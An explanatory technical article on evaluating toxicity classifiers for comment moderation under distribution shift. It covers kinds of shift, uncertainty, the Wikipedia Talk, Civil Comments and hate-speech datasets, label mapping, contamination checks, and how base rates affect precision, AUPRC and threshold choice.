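# Testing toxicity classifiers and their uncertainty on familiar and unfamiliar comment data

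## What a toxicity classifier estimates and why the source of the comments matters

A toxicity classifier is a program that estimates the probability that an online comment is toxic, meaning that people would judge it abusive. The estimate is a number between 0 and 1 called the toxicity score. News sites, forums and social networks use these scores to hide comments or to choose which ones a human moderator should read. Perspective API, a scoring service from Google's Jigsaw unit, is a well-known example. Most classifiers today are neural networks trained on comments labeled by human raters. Those comments usually come from one source and period, while the classifier is used on comments from another, so good results on comments like the training data are only weak evidence that it will work well in use.

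York and McSherry (2026) call automated moderation "the new norm" in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, a two-part series for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, and trace how it became so. In 2017, Facebook described its use of AI against violent extremist posts as "fairly recent". When the pandemic emptied moderation offices in 2020, platforms relied more on software, and they kept doing so after the emergency ended. The EU's Digital Services Act now gives some idea of the volume, because it requires platforms to file a statement for each moderation action that affects a user. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected 630.27 million statements from eight platforms for the second half of 2025. TikTok processed 91% of its own by fully automated means. X marked nearly all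 of its statements as involving no automation, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible given how fast the decisions came. The counts cover videos, accounts and advertisements as well as comments.

### From raters to action

In a hypothetical example, a research team asks ten raters whether this comment from an online encyclopedia's discussion page is toxic: "Brilliant edit, genius. Now nobody can find the references." Six say yes, so the rater fraction, the share of raters who called the comment toxic, is 0.6. The team labels a comment 1 (toxic) if the rater fraction is at least 0.5 and 0 otherwise, so this comment gets a 1.

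A training set contains many thousands of such pairs of text and label. The network uses its weights to turn a text x into a single number f(x), which the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−f(x))), converts to a score between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a penalty, which is −log(score) for each toxic comment and −log(1 − score) for each non-toxic one. The average penalty is smallest when the score equals p(y=1|x), the probability of the label "toxic" given the text, which is why the score can be interpreted as a probability.

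Suppose the team kept this remark out of the training set, and the finished classifier gives it a score of 0.80. The site's threshold, the score above which it treats a comment as toxic, is 0.5, so the software hides the remark and queues it for review. A moderator opens the thread, finds two old acquaintances teasing each other, and restores the remark. But moderators get through only part of the queue, and the remark would have stayed hidden if nobody had reached it.

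The correct score for a comment depends on the labeling rule as much as on the text. Suppose 60% of all possible raters would call the remark toxic. The probability that at least half of a new panel of ten would call it toxic is then 0.83, so the classifier's score of 0.80 is close to right. If the team had required seven votes out of ten, the probability would be 0.38, and the same score would be much too high.

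An in-domain test scores the classifier on held-out comments, which come from the same source as the training data but were not used in training. An out-of-domain test uses comments from a different source, period, community or labeling scheme. In *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*, Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021) built a benchmark based on this contrast. They used Wikipedia discussions from 2004 to 2015 for training and comments from about 50 English-language news sites, from 2015 to 2017, to represent real use. Distribution shift is any difference between the training data and the data a classifier receives in use.

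### Three kinds of shift

A collection of labeled comments has a joint distribution p(x, y), which is how often each text x occurs with each label y. We can factor this distribution in two ways.

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x) = p(y) p(x|y)

Here p(x) is the mix of texts, p(y|x) is the chance that a given text carries a given label, p(y) is the base rate (the shares of comments labeled toxic and non-toxic), and p(x|y) is the mix of texts within each label. Damke and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs*, derive the usual kinds of shift by letting one factor in a pair change while the other stays fixed.

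In covariate shift, the mix of comments, p(x), changes but p(y|x) does not. For example, a classifier trained on quarrels over encyclopedia articles might be used on a football forum, where the comments concern referees and transfers but raters would still judge any given sentence the same way. The classifier can make errors there because the network fitted p(y|x) only where it had training text and must extrapolate to the forum's comments.

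Label shift, or prior probability shift, is a change in the base rate while p(x|y) stays put. Toxic comments look just as they did, but there are more of them or fewer. A forum that starts to require registration could lose half its abuse in this way. The effect on the score follows from Bayes' rule, which multiplies the evidence in the text by the prior odds:

odds of toxic given x = [p(x|toxic) / p(x|non-toxic)] × [p(toxic) / p(non-toxic)]

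Kivlichan and colleagues give base rates of 9.6% for their Wikipedia comments and roughly 2.5% for the news comments. Those rates correspond to prior odds of 0.106 and 0.026, so moving from Wikipedia to the news sites multiplies the odds for every comment by about 0.24. If only the base rate differed, the sarcastic remark that scored 0.80 (odds of 4 to 1) should score 0.49 on the news sites, which is just under the threshold, so the site should have left it up. The change would lower every comment's probability but keep the comments in the same order from least to most toxic. González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023) point out in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* that a change in the base rate alters p(y|x) even when the meaning of the classes stays the same, so a classifier calibrated on one sample (its stated probabilities match the observed frequencies there) will in general be miscalibrated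 on the other.

Concept shift is a change in what counts as toxic, so p(y|x) changes. For example, a site may rewrite its rules to prohibit mocking another user's competence, which it once tolerated. Concept shift can also happen when nobody's opinion of the comments changes, because González and colleagues include moving the cutoff on a continuous quantity. Raising the number of votes required for a toxic label from five in ten to seven is such a case.

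In practice, a change of source usually changes several things at once. From the encyclopedia to the news site, the subjects change and the base rate falls by almost three quarters. The raters, their instructions and the cutoff may also differ, and if they do, part of that fall reflects the labeling rather than politer commenters. González and colleagues give an example from Twitter, which doubled its length limit to 280 characters in 2017. For anyone tracking opinion about a politician, the longer tweets changed the text while the opinions were also changing for unrelated reasons. One family of such combined changes is called *factorizable joint shift*, and *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) proves that every member of it amounts to a label shift and a covariate shift, one after the other. Many cases fall outside this family, including many changes in the labeling rules.

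It is also hard to tell which shift has occurred. Damke and Hüllermeier call the difference between covariate and label shift subtle, largely a matter of whether one takes the text to cause the label or the label to cause the text. Moderation fits both views. Raters choose a label after reading a comment, so the text can be seen as the cause. But hostile newcomers set out to abuse people before they write anything, which makes the label the cause. Under the assumptions of *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023), where the new data come without labels, the data alone cannot distinguish the two shifts, so someone has to label a sample of the new comments.

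*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) uses labels from both the old and the new data to split the rise in average error into two parts. The covariate part is the extra error that would appear if the texts changed but the relation between text and label stayed the same. The outcome part is the extra error from a change in that relation. The paper applies this method to news comments, treating comments that mention women as the new data and all others as the old. Overall accuracy fell by only 1.3%, but the test found evidence of a subgroup, making up at least 5% of the comments, in which covariate shift lowered accuracy by more than 5%. Comments in this subgroup dealt more with politics, race and identity. There was no evidence of an outcome shift (p = 0.83), which is unsurprising because both groups came from one dataset with one labeling scheme. An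 outcome shift could still occur when the new comments come from a different dataset.

### Data uncertainty and model uncertainty

A score can be unreliable because the comment is ambiguous or because the classifier never learned about comments like it. Kivlichan and colleagues call the first data uncertainty and the second model uncertainty. Data uncertainty comes from labeling, when raters interpret a comment or the guidelines differently. Model uncertainty comes from gaps in the training data, such as new words and misspellings. More training data can reduce model uncertainty but does not remove data uncertainty. Other machine learning research calls these *aleatoric* and *epistemic* uncertainty, respectively.

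The "Brilliant edit, genius" remark shows data uncertainty. Six out of ten raters read it as an insult, and a million more labeled comments would not settle the disagreement. A different input might help, such as the rest of the thread, which the moderator had. Not every mistake about sarcasm comes from data uncertainty, however. Sarcasm accounts for 22.5% of the errors of *MUTEX* (2026), a system that marks toxic passages in Urdu, and some of those passages may be clear to a fluent reader. Labels can also be wrong. *Exploring ChatGPT for Toxicity Detection in GitHub* (2023) attributes 16 of ChatGPT's apparent errors on programmers' comments to sarcasm or irony and 46 to mistakes by the human labelers.

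Model uncertainty would be high if, for example, a forum began using "lampfish" as an insult after a classifier's training data was collected. Ten raters from the forum would all mark "Only a lampfish would write this" as toxic, so there would be hardly any data uncertainty. But the classifier would have had no examples of the word to learn from. A few hundred labeled examples would probably fix the problem. Coded terms cause this kind of failure in practice. The detector in *ToXCL* (2024) and the models it was compared with all struggled with the hashtag "#noamnesty".

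A network with a single fixed set of weights computes f(x) for any text, and no term in the calculation measures how far that text lies from the training data. Nothing in the sigmoid formula moves the score toward 0.5 to signal ignorance when a comment is unfamiliar. The lampfish comment might score 0.03, because the other words in the sentence are mild and push f(x) well below zero. A harmless comment can just as easily score 0.97 if it contains a word that appeared mainly in abusive training comments. The score reflects ambiguity in the training data, and a comment unlike that data can get an extreme score by accident.

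Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) showed the effect with images in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*. They trained networks on handwritten digits and then tested them on Not-MNIST, a collection of images that contains no digits. Every answer was bound to be wrong, yet most of the methods they compared gave answers with high confidence. They also found that adjusting the probabilities on data from the training source made them accurate for that source but didn't guarantee accuracy on shifted data. Because classifying digits is very different from classifying insults, the experiment is little help in estimating how often a toxicity classifier fails this way, but it does show that a high score can be unfounded.

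### What errors cost

Missed abuse stays on the page, where its target can read it. In *DriftGuard*, Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026) treat missed abuse as the main safety problem under shift, because harassers change their vocabulary and targets in response to enforcement. Classifiers can miss a lot of abuse even when nobody is deliberately evading them. In the figures that Trujillo and colleagues gathered from the platforms' own reports, Facebook gives its automated systems a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 0.52, meaning that 96% of what the systems flagged broke the rules and that they caught 52% of all rule-breaking content.

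Wrongful removals affect some groups more than others. According to EFF, leaked Meta documents showed that the company's algorithms for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic posts 77% of the time (the wording leaves the denominator unclear), while much hate speech went undetected. EFF relays a partial explanation, which is that labeled training datasets in Maghrebi Arabic and Kiswahili contain inconsistencies because companies hire few annotators who speak the languages and because the languages change. Platforms do correct some mistakes. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that they reversed almost 50 million decisions in two years, across all kinds of content and accounts. *Plattformen schludern bei Hassrede und Accountsperren* (Glismann, 2026) reports that Appeals Centre Europe, which settles disputes between users and platforms,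 found the platforms wrong in more than 1,700 cases. The complaints concerned both excessive and insufficient removal.

At a base rate of 2.5%, a moderator who reads comments at random goes through 39 harmless ones for every toxic one, so the value of the moderator's time depends heavily on how the software fills the queue. A classifier that gives extreme scores to unfamiliar comments can put harmless remarks that happen to contain a suspect word at the top of the queue and leave out the lampfish comment. EFF considers the primary benefit of automation to be relief for moderators, who often do this work for little pay and in conditions that seriously harm their mental health. It recommends that software flag and prioritize content while people handle context and sensitive cases. It also endorses the Santa Clara Principles, a set of standards for platforms, under which a company should automate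 removals only with "sufficiently high confidence in the quality and accuracy" of the process.

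## Choosing comment datasets that contain a known shift

An out-of-domain test needs at least two labeled collections of comments. Collections from different sources usually differ in several ways at once, so it helps to know how the researchers chose and labeled the comments in each one.

### The Wikipedia Talk corpus

Wikipedia's editors discuss articles and each other's conduct on "talk pages". In *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) collected 63 million talk-page comments from 2004 to 2015. They used each page's saved history because editors usually remove personal attacks quickly, so the current page would lack them. They compared successive versions and kept the added text, so some of the "comments" are changes to earlier ones.

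Crowdworkers labeled 115,737 of these comments. At least ten people answered the question "Does the comment contain a personal attack or harassment?" for each comment. Their agreement was moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.45 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level), in line with other crowdsourced studies of online abuse.

In a random sample of 37,611 Wikipedia comments, most raters saw a personal attack in only 0.9%, which leaves a classifier few examples to learn from. The researchers therefore added 78,126 comments by users whom Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks, taking the five comments that each user wrote around the time of a block. Attacks made up 16.9% of the added comments and 11.7% of the combined corpus. The base rate of attacks in the corpus depends mainly on how many comments came from blocked users.

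Another set of labels for the corpus covers toxicity, which is broader than personal attack. About ten raters placed each comment on a five-step scale from very toxic to very healthy, according to *Towards non-toxic landscapes* (2019). Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko count 15,362 toxic comments among about 160,000, or 9.6%, in *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse* (2020). This version also includes comments by blocked users. The release that Kivlichan and colleagues used has 223,549 comments, with the same percentage labeled toxic.

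Much of the corpus is about Wikipedia itself. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko used word statistics to sort the comments into 20 topics and found that 54% of the comments fell into topics such as page deletions, sources and formatting. These topics contained 58% of the non-toxic comments but only 18% of the toxic ones. A classifier can therefore learn to treat talk of editing as a sign that a comment is non-toxic, which raises its score on held-out Wikipedia comments but helps little elsewhere.

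### Civil Comments

Kivlichan and colleagues took their news comments from the archive of Civil Comments, a former commenting platform for news sites. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) published labels for 1,804,875 of the archive's roughly 2 million comments in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*. Raters chose between "very toxic", "toxic", "hard to say" and "not toxic", where toxic meant rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone want to leave a discussion. The Wikipedia definition is nearly the same. The dataset gives the fraction of raters who judged each comment toxic, so users have to choose the cutoff above which a comment counts as toxic.

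Most comments had few raters. *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023) reports that each comment had up to ten raters, except for a selected few that had more. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, analyzed 1.25 million of the comments and found that 66% had four raters. The raters saw each comment without the one it replied to, so they would often have missed the kind of context that let the moderator in the "Brilliant edit, genius" example recognize a joke.

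For about 450,000 comments, raters also recorded which genders, religions, ethnicities, sexual orientations and disabilities the text mentions. Models preselected some of these comments to show raters identity content often, so this subset is not a random sample. The toxic share is 8.0% in the whole dataset, 13.7% in comments that mention women and 28.4% in comments that mention homosexual people. Researchers can use the identity labels to test shift within one corpus. For example, in CivilComments-WILDS, part of *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) treat demographic groups as separate domains.

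### Smaller collections of hateful text

Three more datasets cover hate speech on social networks. Davidson, named after its first author, has 24,802 tweets that crowdworkers labeled as hate speech, offensive language or neither. HatEval, from a 2019 research competition, covers hate against women and immigrants on Twitter. HateXplain has posts from Twitter and Gab, each labeled by three annotators, and records the reasons for their labels. *Self-Train, Then Buy* (Shubeli, Vilenchik and Golan, 2026) tests classifiers on every ordered pair of these three datasets.

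Other collections contain abuse without the usual warning words. Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) report in *TOXIGEN* that 97% of the 22,584 tweets in Implicit Hate contain no profanity, slurs or swearwords. DynaHate has 41,134 texts from a contest in which people tried to write things that a classifier would get wrong.

Hartvigsen and colleagues built ToxiGen, a dataset of 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups, all written by the language model GPT-3. They gave the model example sentences about one group, either all toxic or all benign, and collected the sentence it produced next. Each statement took the label of its examples, and about half are labeled toxic. For 14,174 of the statements, they also used a hate classifier's scores to steer GPT-3 toward sentences that the classifier would misjudge. Annotators who checked a difficult subset judged 94.5% of the statements labeled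 toxic to be hate speech.

The last column of the table lists the main changes that a classifier trained on Wikipedia toxicity labels would encounter.

| Corpus | Source and unit | Period | Label question | Raters per item | Base rate | What changes from the training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia Talk, toxicity | Talk-page comments | 2004–2015 | Toxic or healthy, in five steps | About 10 | 9.6% | Nothing (in-domain test) |
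| Wikipedia Talk, attacks | Talk-page comments | 2004–2015 | Personal attack or harassment? | At least 10 | 11.7%; 0.9% in random sample | Mainly the label question |
| Civil Comments | Comments on about 50 news sites | 2015–2017 | Toxic, in four options | 4 for most comments | About 8% at a cutoff of 0.5 | Subjects, sites, period, number of raters |
| Davidson | Tweets | Published 2017 | Hate speech, offensive or neither? | Crowdworkers | 5.0% hate | Platform and label question |
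| HatEval | Tweets | Published 2019 | Hateful toward women or immigrants? | Crowdworkers | About 41% | Platform, targets, label question |
| HateXplain | Twitter and Gab posts | Published 2021 | Hate speech, offensive or neither? | 3 | About 41% after mapping | Platforms and label question |
| Implicit Hate | Tweets | Published 2021 | Hateful? | — | 39.6% | Open insults give way to veiled hate |
| DynaHate | Texts written to fool a classifier | Published 2021 | Hateful? | — | 53.9% | Deliberate evasion, label question |
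| ToxiGen | GPT-3 statements | Published 2022 | Set by the prompt | People checked a test set | 50.1% | Machine-written, mostly veiled text |

Civil Comments is the best dataset to pair with Wikipedia for testing a change of subject and community, because the definition of "toxic" stays nearly the same. Switching to the attack labels changes the labeling question but keeps the source the same. The hate-speech collections differ from Wikipedia in both platform and definition.

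### How the cutoff and the sampling change the base rate

Published shares of toxic comments in Civil Comments range from 2.5% to 37%. The usual cutoff is a rater fraction of 0.5, which *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) adopts as common practice. Yue and Vance count a comment as toxic if at least half of its raters call it toxic or very toxic, and they find that 7.6% of comments in reply threads are toxic. Borkan and colleagues report a similar share, 8.0%, for the larger dataset, so "about 8%" is a fair figure for this cutoff.

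Kivlichan and colleagues count 50,350 of 1,999,514 comments (2.5%) as toxic. They state no cutoff, but they must have required more than half of a comment's raters to call it toxic. Yue and Vance's threads alone contain about 95,000 comments that at least half of the raters called toxic, nearly twice Kivlichan and colleagues' total for the whole corpus. For a comment with four raters, a cutoff above one half requires at least three votes (0.75), so comments on which the raters tied do not count as toxic.

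The 37% comes from *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (Yadav, 2026), which also uses a cutoff of 0.5. Yadav studies disagreement between raters, so he or she built a sample of 119,442 comments that overrepresents those with a rater fraction between 0.2 and 0.8. Adding a random sample of 24,965 comments and removing overlaps gives a dataset of 142,658 comments. If 8% of the random sample is toxic, the toxic share of the rest must be a little over 40%. Yadav marked the random comments so that they can still be used for estimates about ordinary traffic, and this precaution is worth copying.

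Conclusions about shift depend on the cutoff for labeling a comment toxic. The sarcastic remark's score should drop from 0.80 to 0.49 on the news sites if their toxic share is 2.5%, but only to 0.77 if it is 8.0%. A share of 8.0% is only a sixth below the Wikipedia share, and even that gap may be an artifact, because comments by blocked users raise the Wikipedia share. A random sample of Wikipedia comments might well be less toxic than the news comments, since only 0.9% of one such sample were personal attacks.

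The number of raters per comment also affects the base rate. Suppose 30% of all possible raters would call a comment toxic, and the comment gets a toxic label if at least half of its panel calls it toxic. A panel of ten then labels the comment toxic with probability 0.15, and a panel of four with probability 0.35. Two corpora can therefore differ in base rate even if they contain the same comments and draw on the same population of raters.

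Some researchers use rules that change the task further. *Towards non-toxic landscapes* counts a Wikipedia comment as toxic if it has at least three toxic votes and more toxic than healthy ones. A comment with three toxic, two healthy and five neutral votes therefore counts as toxic, although seven of its ten raters did not call it toxic. *Simple Text Detoxification by Identifying a Linear Toxic Subspace* (2021) keeps only Civil Comments with a rater fraction above 0.75 or exactly 0. This removes the disputed comments, which are the hardest to classify and for which uncertainty estimates are most useful.

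A classifier can also be trained directly on the rater fraction. When Wulczyn and colleagues did this with their best type of model, it ranked comments slightly better, even when they judged it against majority labels. But the score then predicts the share of raters who would object, whereas the score from a classifier trained on majority labels predicts the chance that most of them would. For the "Brilliant edit, genius" remark, the correct score is 0.60 for the first classifier and 0.83 for the second. A test should compare the score with the quantity it was trained to predict and state the cutoff. Repeating the test at another cutoff, such as 0.7, shows how much the result depends on the cutoff.

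### When the label question changes

"Toxic", "hateful" and "abusive" mean different things. Toxicity concerns a comment's effect on a conversation. In *Towards generalisable hate speech detection*, Yin and Zubiaga (2021) define hate speech as an attack on a group, or on a member of it, based on identity such as religion or ethnicity. They describe abusive language as involving an intention to harm. The sarcastic comment "Brilliant edit, genius" may be toxic, but it isn't hate speech. A politely worded claim that some ethnic group is fit only for manual work is hateful, but raters who look for rudeness might not flag it.

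Suppose that of 1,000 posts, 100 are hateful, 300 are rude but not hateful, and 600 are neither. A perfect toxicity classifier flags the 400 hateful or rude posts. If we score it against hate labels, its accuracy drops from 100% to 70% and its precision from 100% to 25%. Better training on toxicity labels could not fix this, because the drop comes entirely from the difference between the definitions of toxicity and hate.

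Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko call such a difference *task formulation bias* and distinguish it from *selection bias*, a difference in topics or base rates. They found that a classifier trained on Wikipedia toxicity generalized best to tweets labeled "abusive" and worst to tweets labeled "sexist". Classes with the same name can also differ in meaning. Yin and Zubiaga describe a comparison of the words used in each class, which found that Davidson's "hate speech" class was very different from the class of the same name in another Twitter dataset.

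To test across such datasets, researchers map each dataset's labels onto a common pair, such as hate and not hate. This can hide differences between the datasets, as the mapping by Shubeli and colleagues shows. In Davidson, they count a tweet as hate if most annotators chose "hate speech", or if most chose "offensive" and at least one chose "hate speech". They drop the other offensive tweets and treat "neither" as not hate. In HateXplain, they drop every post with an offensive majority and count all remaining posts without a hate majority as not hate.

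As a result, a Davidson tweet with two votes for "offensive" and one for "hate speech" counts as hateful, while a HateXplain post with the same votes is left out of the test. If three HateXplain annotators give three different answers, the post counts as not hate, even though one of them called it hate speech.

The mapping also changes what a test on Davidson measures. It keeps only 8,904 of the tweets and raises the hate share of the test set to 52.6%, from 5.0% in the original. For 69.8% of the tweets in the new hate class, most annotators had chosen "offensive". The mapping removes the rude tweets that no annotator called hateful, so a classifier can do well by detecting offensive language, as Shubeli and colleagues point out.

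A mapping between label sets is easier to defend if the team fixes it before seeing any scores and reports how many items each rule removes. The original classes should stay in the data so that the team can report results separately for hateful, offensive and harmless posts. If the definitions differ too much to map, it is better to have people relabel a few hundred test comments using the question that the training set's annotators answered. The difference between the scores on the old and new labels then estimates how much of the fall in performance comes from the change in definition.

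### Checks to make before testing

The simplest check is for repeated texts. Shubeli and colleagues found 120 texts in both the annotated training and test parts of ToxiGen, and removed them from the training part. They also removed duplicates from HatEval's official test set, and tweets that appear in its training data. Preparing the data can also create copies. Yin and Zubiaga describe a study that duplicated posts from the rarer class before splitting the data, so copies of the same post could end up on both sides of the split and raise the score.

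Comments can also be related without being identical. The 1.25 million news comments that Yue and Vance studied belong to 270,967 threads under 57,769 articles, an average of 22 comments per article. A random split puts comments about the same event, and often from the same argument, in both training and test data. Comments by Wikipedia's blocked users pose a similar problem, because the corpus contains up to five from around each block. If 60% of the comments are randomly assigned to training, there is a 97% chance that a test comment from a complete group of five has at least one of the other four in the training set. The classifier can then benefit from having seen insults that the same person often uses. This raises the in-domain score and makes the later drop on other data look larger than it is. Splitting by author or article avoids the problem by keeping all comments from the same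 author or article on one side of the split.

A dataset's official split can itself contain a shift. Shubeli and colleagues made their main comparison within HatEval's released training data because, they note, annotators labeled tweets containing certain hashtags or terms as hate at different rates in the training and test sets.

Whether a dataset is unfamiliar also depends on what the classifier was previously trained on. Yue and Vance list three public classifiers trained at least partly on Civil Comments labels, including one version of Detoxify, a widely used open-source tool. Civil Comments is an in-domain test for these classifiers, whatever training data the experimenter uses. Yadav treats Perspective the same way and reports such systems separately as "contaminated specialists".

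Large language models are harder to check, because developers train them on text from across the web. Shubeli and colleagues searched for each test text in Dolma 1.7, the public collection of 3.4 billion documents used to train the OLMo models. They counted a match if the whole text appeared or, for longer texts, if any 13 consecutive words did. In total, 55.6% of the Davidson test texts, 60.0% of HatEval's and 33.7% of HateXplain's matched. The models were not consistently more accurate on the matching texts, but those texts differed from the rest in type and in the proportion that were hateful, so the comparison doesn't show whether the models had memorized any of them.

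A model may also have seen a test comment with or without its label. Only 0.2% to 0.7% of the test texts appeared in the data for the models' later training stages, but most of those matches were in exercises that included the label. The length of the matching window also affects how many texts are flagged. On ToxiGen, the 13-word rule and the whole-text search together removed 60 of 940 test texts, whereas a looser 8-word rule would have flagged about half of all texts, mostly because of ordinary English phrases.

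None of this is possible for models such as LLaMA-3, whose developer keeps the training data private. For those, Shubeli and colleagues recommend a newly collected dataset or one that dates from after the model's training. New comments need labeling, and they also bring new topics and slang, so the test also measures a shift in time.

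## Scoring predictions when toxic comments are rare

Some common performance measures depend on the base rate, so they can rise or fall between two datasets even if the classifier separates toxic from non-toxic comments equally well in both. Other measures don't depend on the base rate, and a test on unfamiliar data needs both kinds.

### Measures at a single threshold

Recall is the share of toxic comments that a classifier flags at a given threshold, and the false positive rate is the share of non-toxic comments that it flags. Each is calculated from only one class, so neither changes when only the base rate changes. Precision, the share of flagged comments that are toxic, does change because it depends on both classes.

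Suppose a classifier has a recall of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 0.05. At the Wikipedia base rate of 9.6%, 1,000 comments include 96 toxic ones, of which it flags about 77. It also flags about 45 of the 904 non-toxic comments, so its precision is 77/122, or 0.63. At a base rate of 2.5%, it flags 20 of the 25 toxic comments and about 49 of the 975 others, for a precision of 0.29. The classifier has not changed, but the data have. The general formula is:

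precision = (base rate × recall) / [base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate]

Accuracy is the share of all comments that the classifier gets right. In this example it rises from 93.6% to 94.6% because the classifier does better on non-toxic comments, which now make up more of the data. With only 2.5% of comments toxic, a program that calls every comment non-toxic would be even more accurate, at 97.5%, but would catch no toxic comments. Accuracy can mislead in practice too. Kivlichan and colleagues found that it rose when they moved from Wikipedia to news comments, although AUROC fell.

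The F1 score combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R), which is low if either is low. Macro F1 averages two F1 scores, one for finding toxic comments and one for finding non-toxic comments. It weights the two classes equally but still changes with the base rate, because precision does.

| Measure | 9.6% toxic | 2.5% toxic | Calling everything non-toxic, 2.5% toxic | Changes with the base rate alone? |
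|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | No |
| False positive rate | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | No |
| Precision | 0.63 | 0.29 | Undefined | Yes |
| Accuracy | 0.936 | 0.946 | 0.975 | Yes |
| F1 for the toxic class | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0 | Yes |
| Macro F1 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.49 | Yes |
| AUROC | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.50 | No |
| AUPRC | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.025 | Yes |

Calculating AUROC and AUPRC for the example classifier also requires assuming that its raw outputs f(x) follow bell curves of equal width for toxic and non-toxic comments.

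Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, measured how prevalence affects precision outside moderation. They tested a rule that detects economic announcements from jumps in stock-index futures prices. On two sets of dates where most had an announcement, the rule's precision averaged 0.955. On a third set, where only 10.5% did, it was 0.183, close to the 0.177 that the formula predicts. They used each set's own recall in the formula, and their counts imply that recall was 0.90 on one set and about 0.67 on the other two. Recall and the false positive rate can also change with a new source of comments, so using Wikipedia's values in the formula may give the wrong precision for another site.

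### Measures over all thresholds

Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false positive rate. The ROC curve plots recall against the false positive rate, and the area under it, AUROC, equals the probability that a random toxic comment scores higher than a random non-toxic one. AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision against recall. Calibration measures such as the Brier score are needed to test whether a score of 0.80 means an 80% chance of toxicity, because AUROC and AUPRC don't show this.

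McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, write the two areas in a form that makes them easy to compare:

AUROC = 1 − E[FPR(t)]

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − base rate) × E[FPR(t) / flag rate(t)]

Here t is the score of a randomly chosen toxic comment, E is the average over all such choices, FPR(t) is the false positive rate at threshold t, and the flag rate is the share of all comments that score above t. The base rate does not affect AUROC, which is always 0.5 when scores are random. AUPRC equals the base rate when scores are random, because the false positive rate then equals the flag rate at every threshold.

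McDermott and colleagues reject the belief, held by many researchers, that AUPRC is the better measure whenever one class is rare. AUPRC divides by the flag rate, so it gives more weight to mistakes among the highest-scoring comments, while AUROC weights every misordered pair equally. The choice should therefore depend on how a site uses the scores. AUPRC suits a site whose moderators read only the top of the queue, but it is less informative about abuse that scores low and stays up.

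AUPRC can also favor groups with a higher base rate. McDermott and colleagues simulated two groups with base rates of 5% and 1%, and repeatedly made whichever change to the scores most improved either AUPRC or AUROC. Choosing by AUPRC mainly helped the 5% group, and in one version of the simulation it made the ranking worse for the 1% group. Choosing by AUROC improved the ranking for both groups. Tests on four real datasets about people gave mixed results where the groups had similar base rates and showed the predicted bias where the rates differed more. Base rates in Civil Comments differ a lot between identities, so both measures are worth reporting.

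Comparisons of AUPRC across datasets should include the base rates. For *HateDay* (2024), Tonneau, Liu and colleagues labeled random samples of 20,000 tweets for each of eight languages and four countries, all from a single day. Perspective's average precision, a standard estimate of AUPRC, was above 0.5 on existing English hate-speech datasets but only 0.10 on the random English tweets. According to *NaijaHate* (2024), a study of Nigerian Twitter, 31% of the texts in English hate-speech datasets are hateful, compared with 0.4% of the random English tweets in *HateDay*. The no-skill value therefore fell from about 0.31 to 0.004, a much larger proportional drop than Perspective's. The low score means that a moderator working from Perspective's flags would read mostly harmless tweets. But the difference in average precision doesn't show that Perspective ranked the random tweets less well. Comparing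 AUROC on both datasets would be a better test of that.

### Choosing a threshold

The share of comments that a classifier flags is:

flag rate = base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate

With the same threshold, the example classifier flags 12.2% of comments at the Wikipedia base rate and 6.9% at the 2.5% base rate. If the language of the comments also changes, recall and the false positive rate change, and the flag rate can rise or fall. The flag rate is also a poor estimate of how much abuse a site has. In the example, the classifier flags 6.9% of comments when only 2.5% are toxic. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (2024) describes counting the items above a threshold as a naive way to estimate the toxic share.

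The simplest rule is to fix the threshold at 0.5. This gives the fewest errors if the scores are accurate probabilities, and it makes sense if a wrongful flag is as bad as a missed toxic comment. The scores often stop being accurate on new data, and a threshold of 0.5 can then produce very different flag rates. Yue and Vance ran two public classifiers at 0.5 on their 1.25 million news comments. One, trained to detect offensive language, flagged 15.5% of the comments and had a recall of 0.77. The other, trained on hate speech, flagged 6.6% and had a recall of 0.16. When both flagged 7.6%, the share that raters had called toxic, their recalls were 0.56 and 0.18. Much of the original gap in recall therefore came from the difference in flag rates.

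The version of Detoxify trained on Wikipedia comments also looks weak partly because of its threshold. At its usual threshold of 0.6, it flagged 3.8% of the news comments and had a recall of 0.35. With a lower threshold that flagged 7.6%, recall rose to 0.54, but precision fell from about 0.70 to 0.54. Whether the lower threshold is better depends on how harmful it is to miss a toxic comment compared with flagging a harmless one.

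A second rule is to fix recall, for example by choosing the threshold that catches 80% of toxic comments in a labeled sample. If only the base rate changes, the same threshold keeps recall at 80%. If anything else changes, the team has to label comments from the new source to find the right threshold. With this rule, the team also can't control how many comments the classifier flags. Tonneau and colleagues estimate that catching more than 80% of hateful tweets with the best public models would require people to review at least 10% of all tweets.

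The third rule fixes the number of flags. The site sorts comments by score and flags as many as its moderators can read. This requires no labels, but the number of flags stays the same when abuse increases. Suppose the example site has a base rate of 2.5% and flags the top 6.9% of comments, for a recall of 0.80. If a wave of abuse raises the base rate to 9.6%, recall falls to about 0.60 under the bell-curve assumption. A fixed threshold would keep recall at 0.80, but the moderators' queue would grow by more than three quarters.

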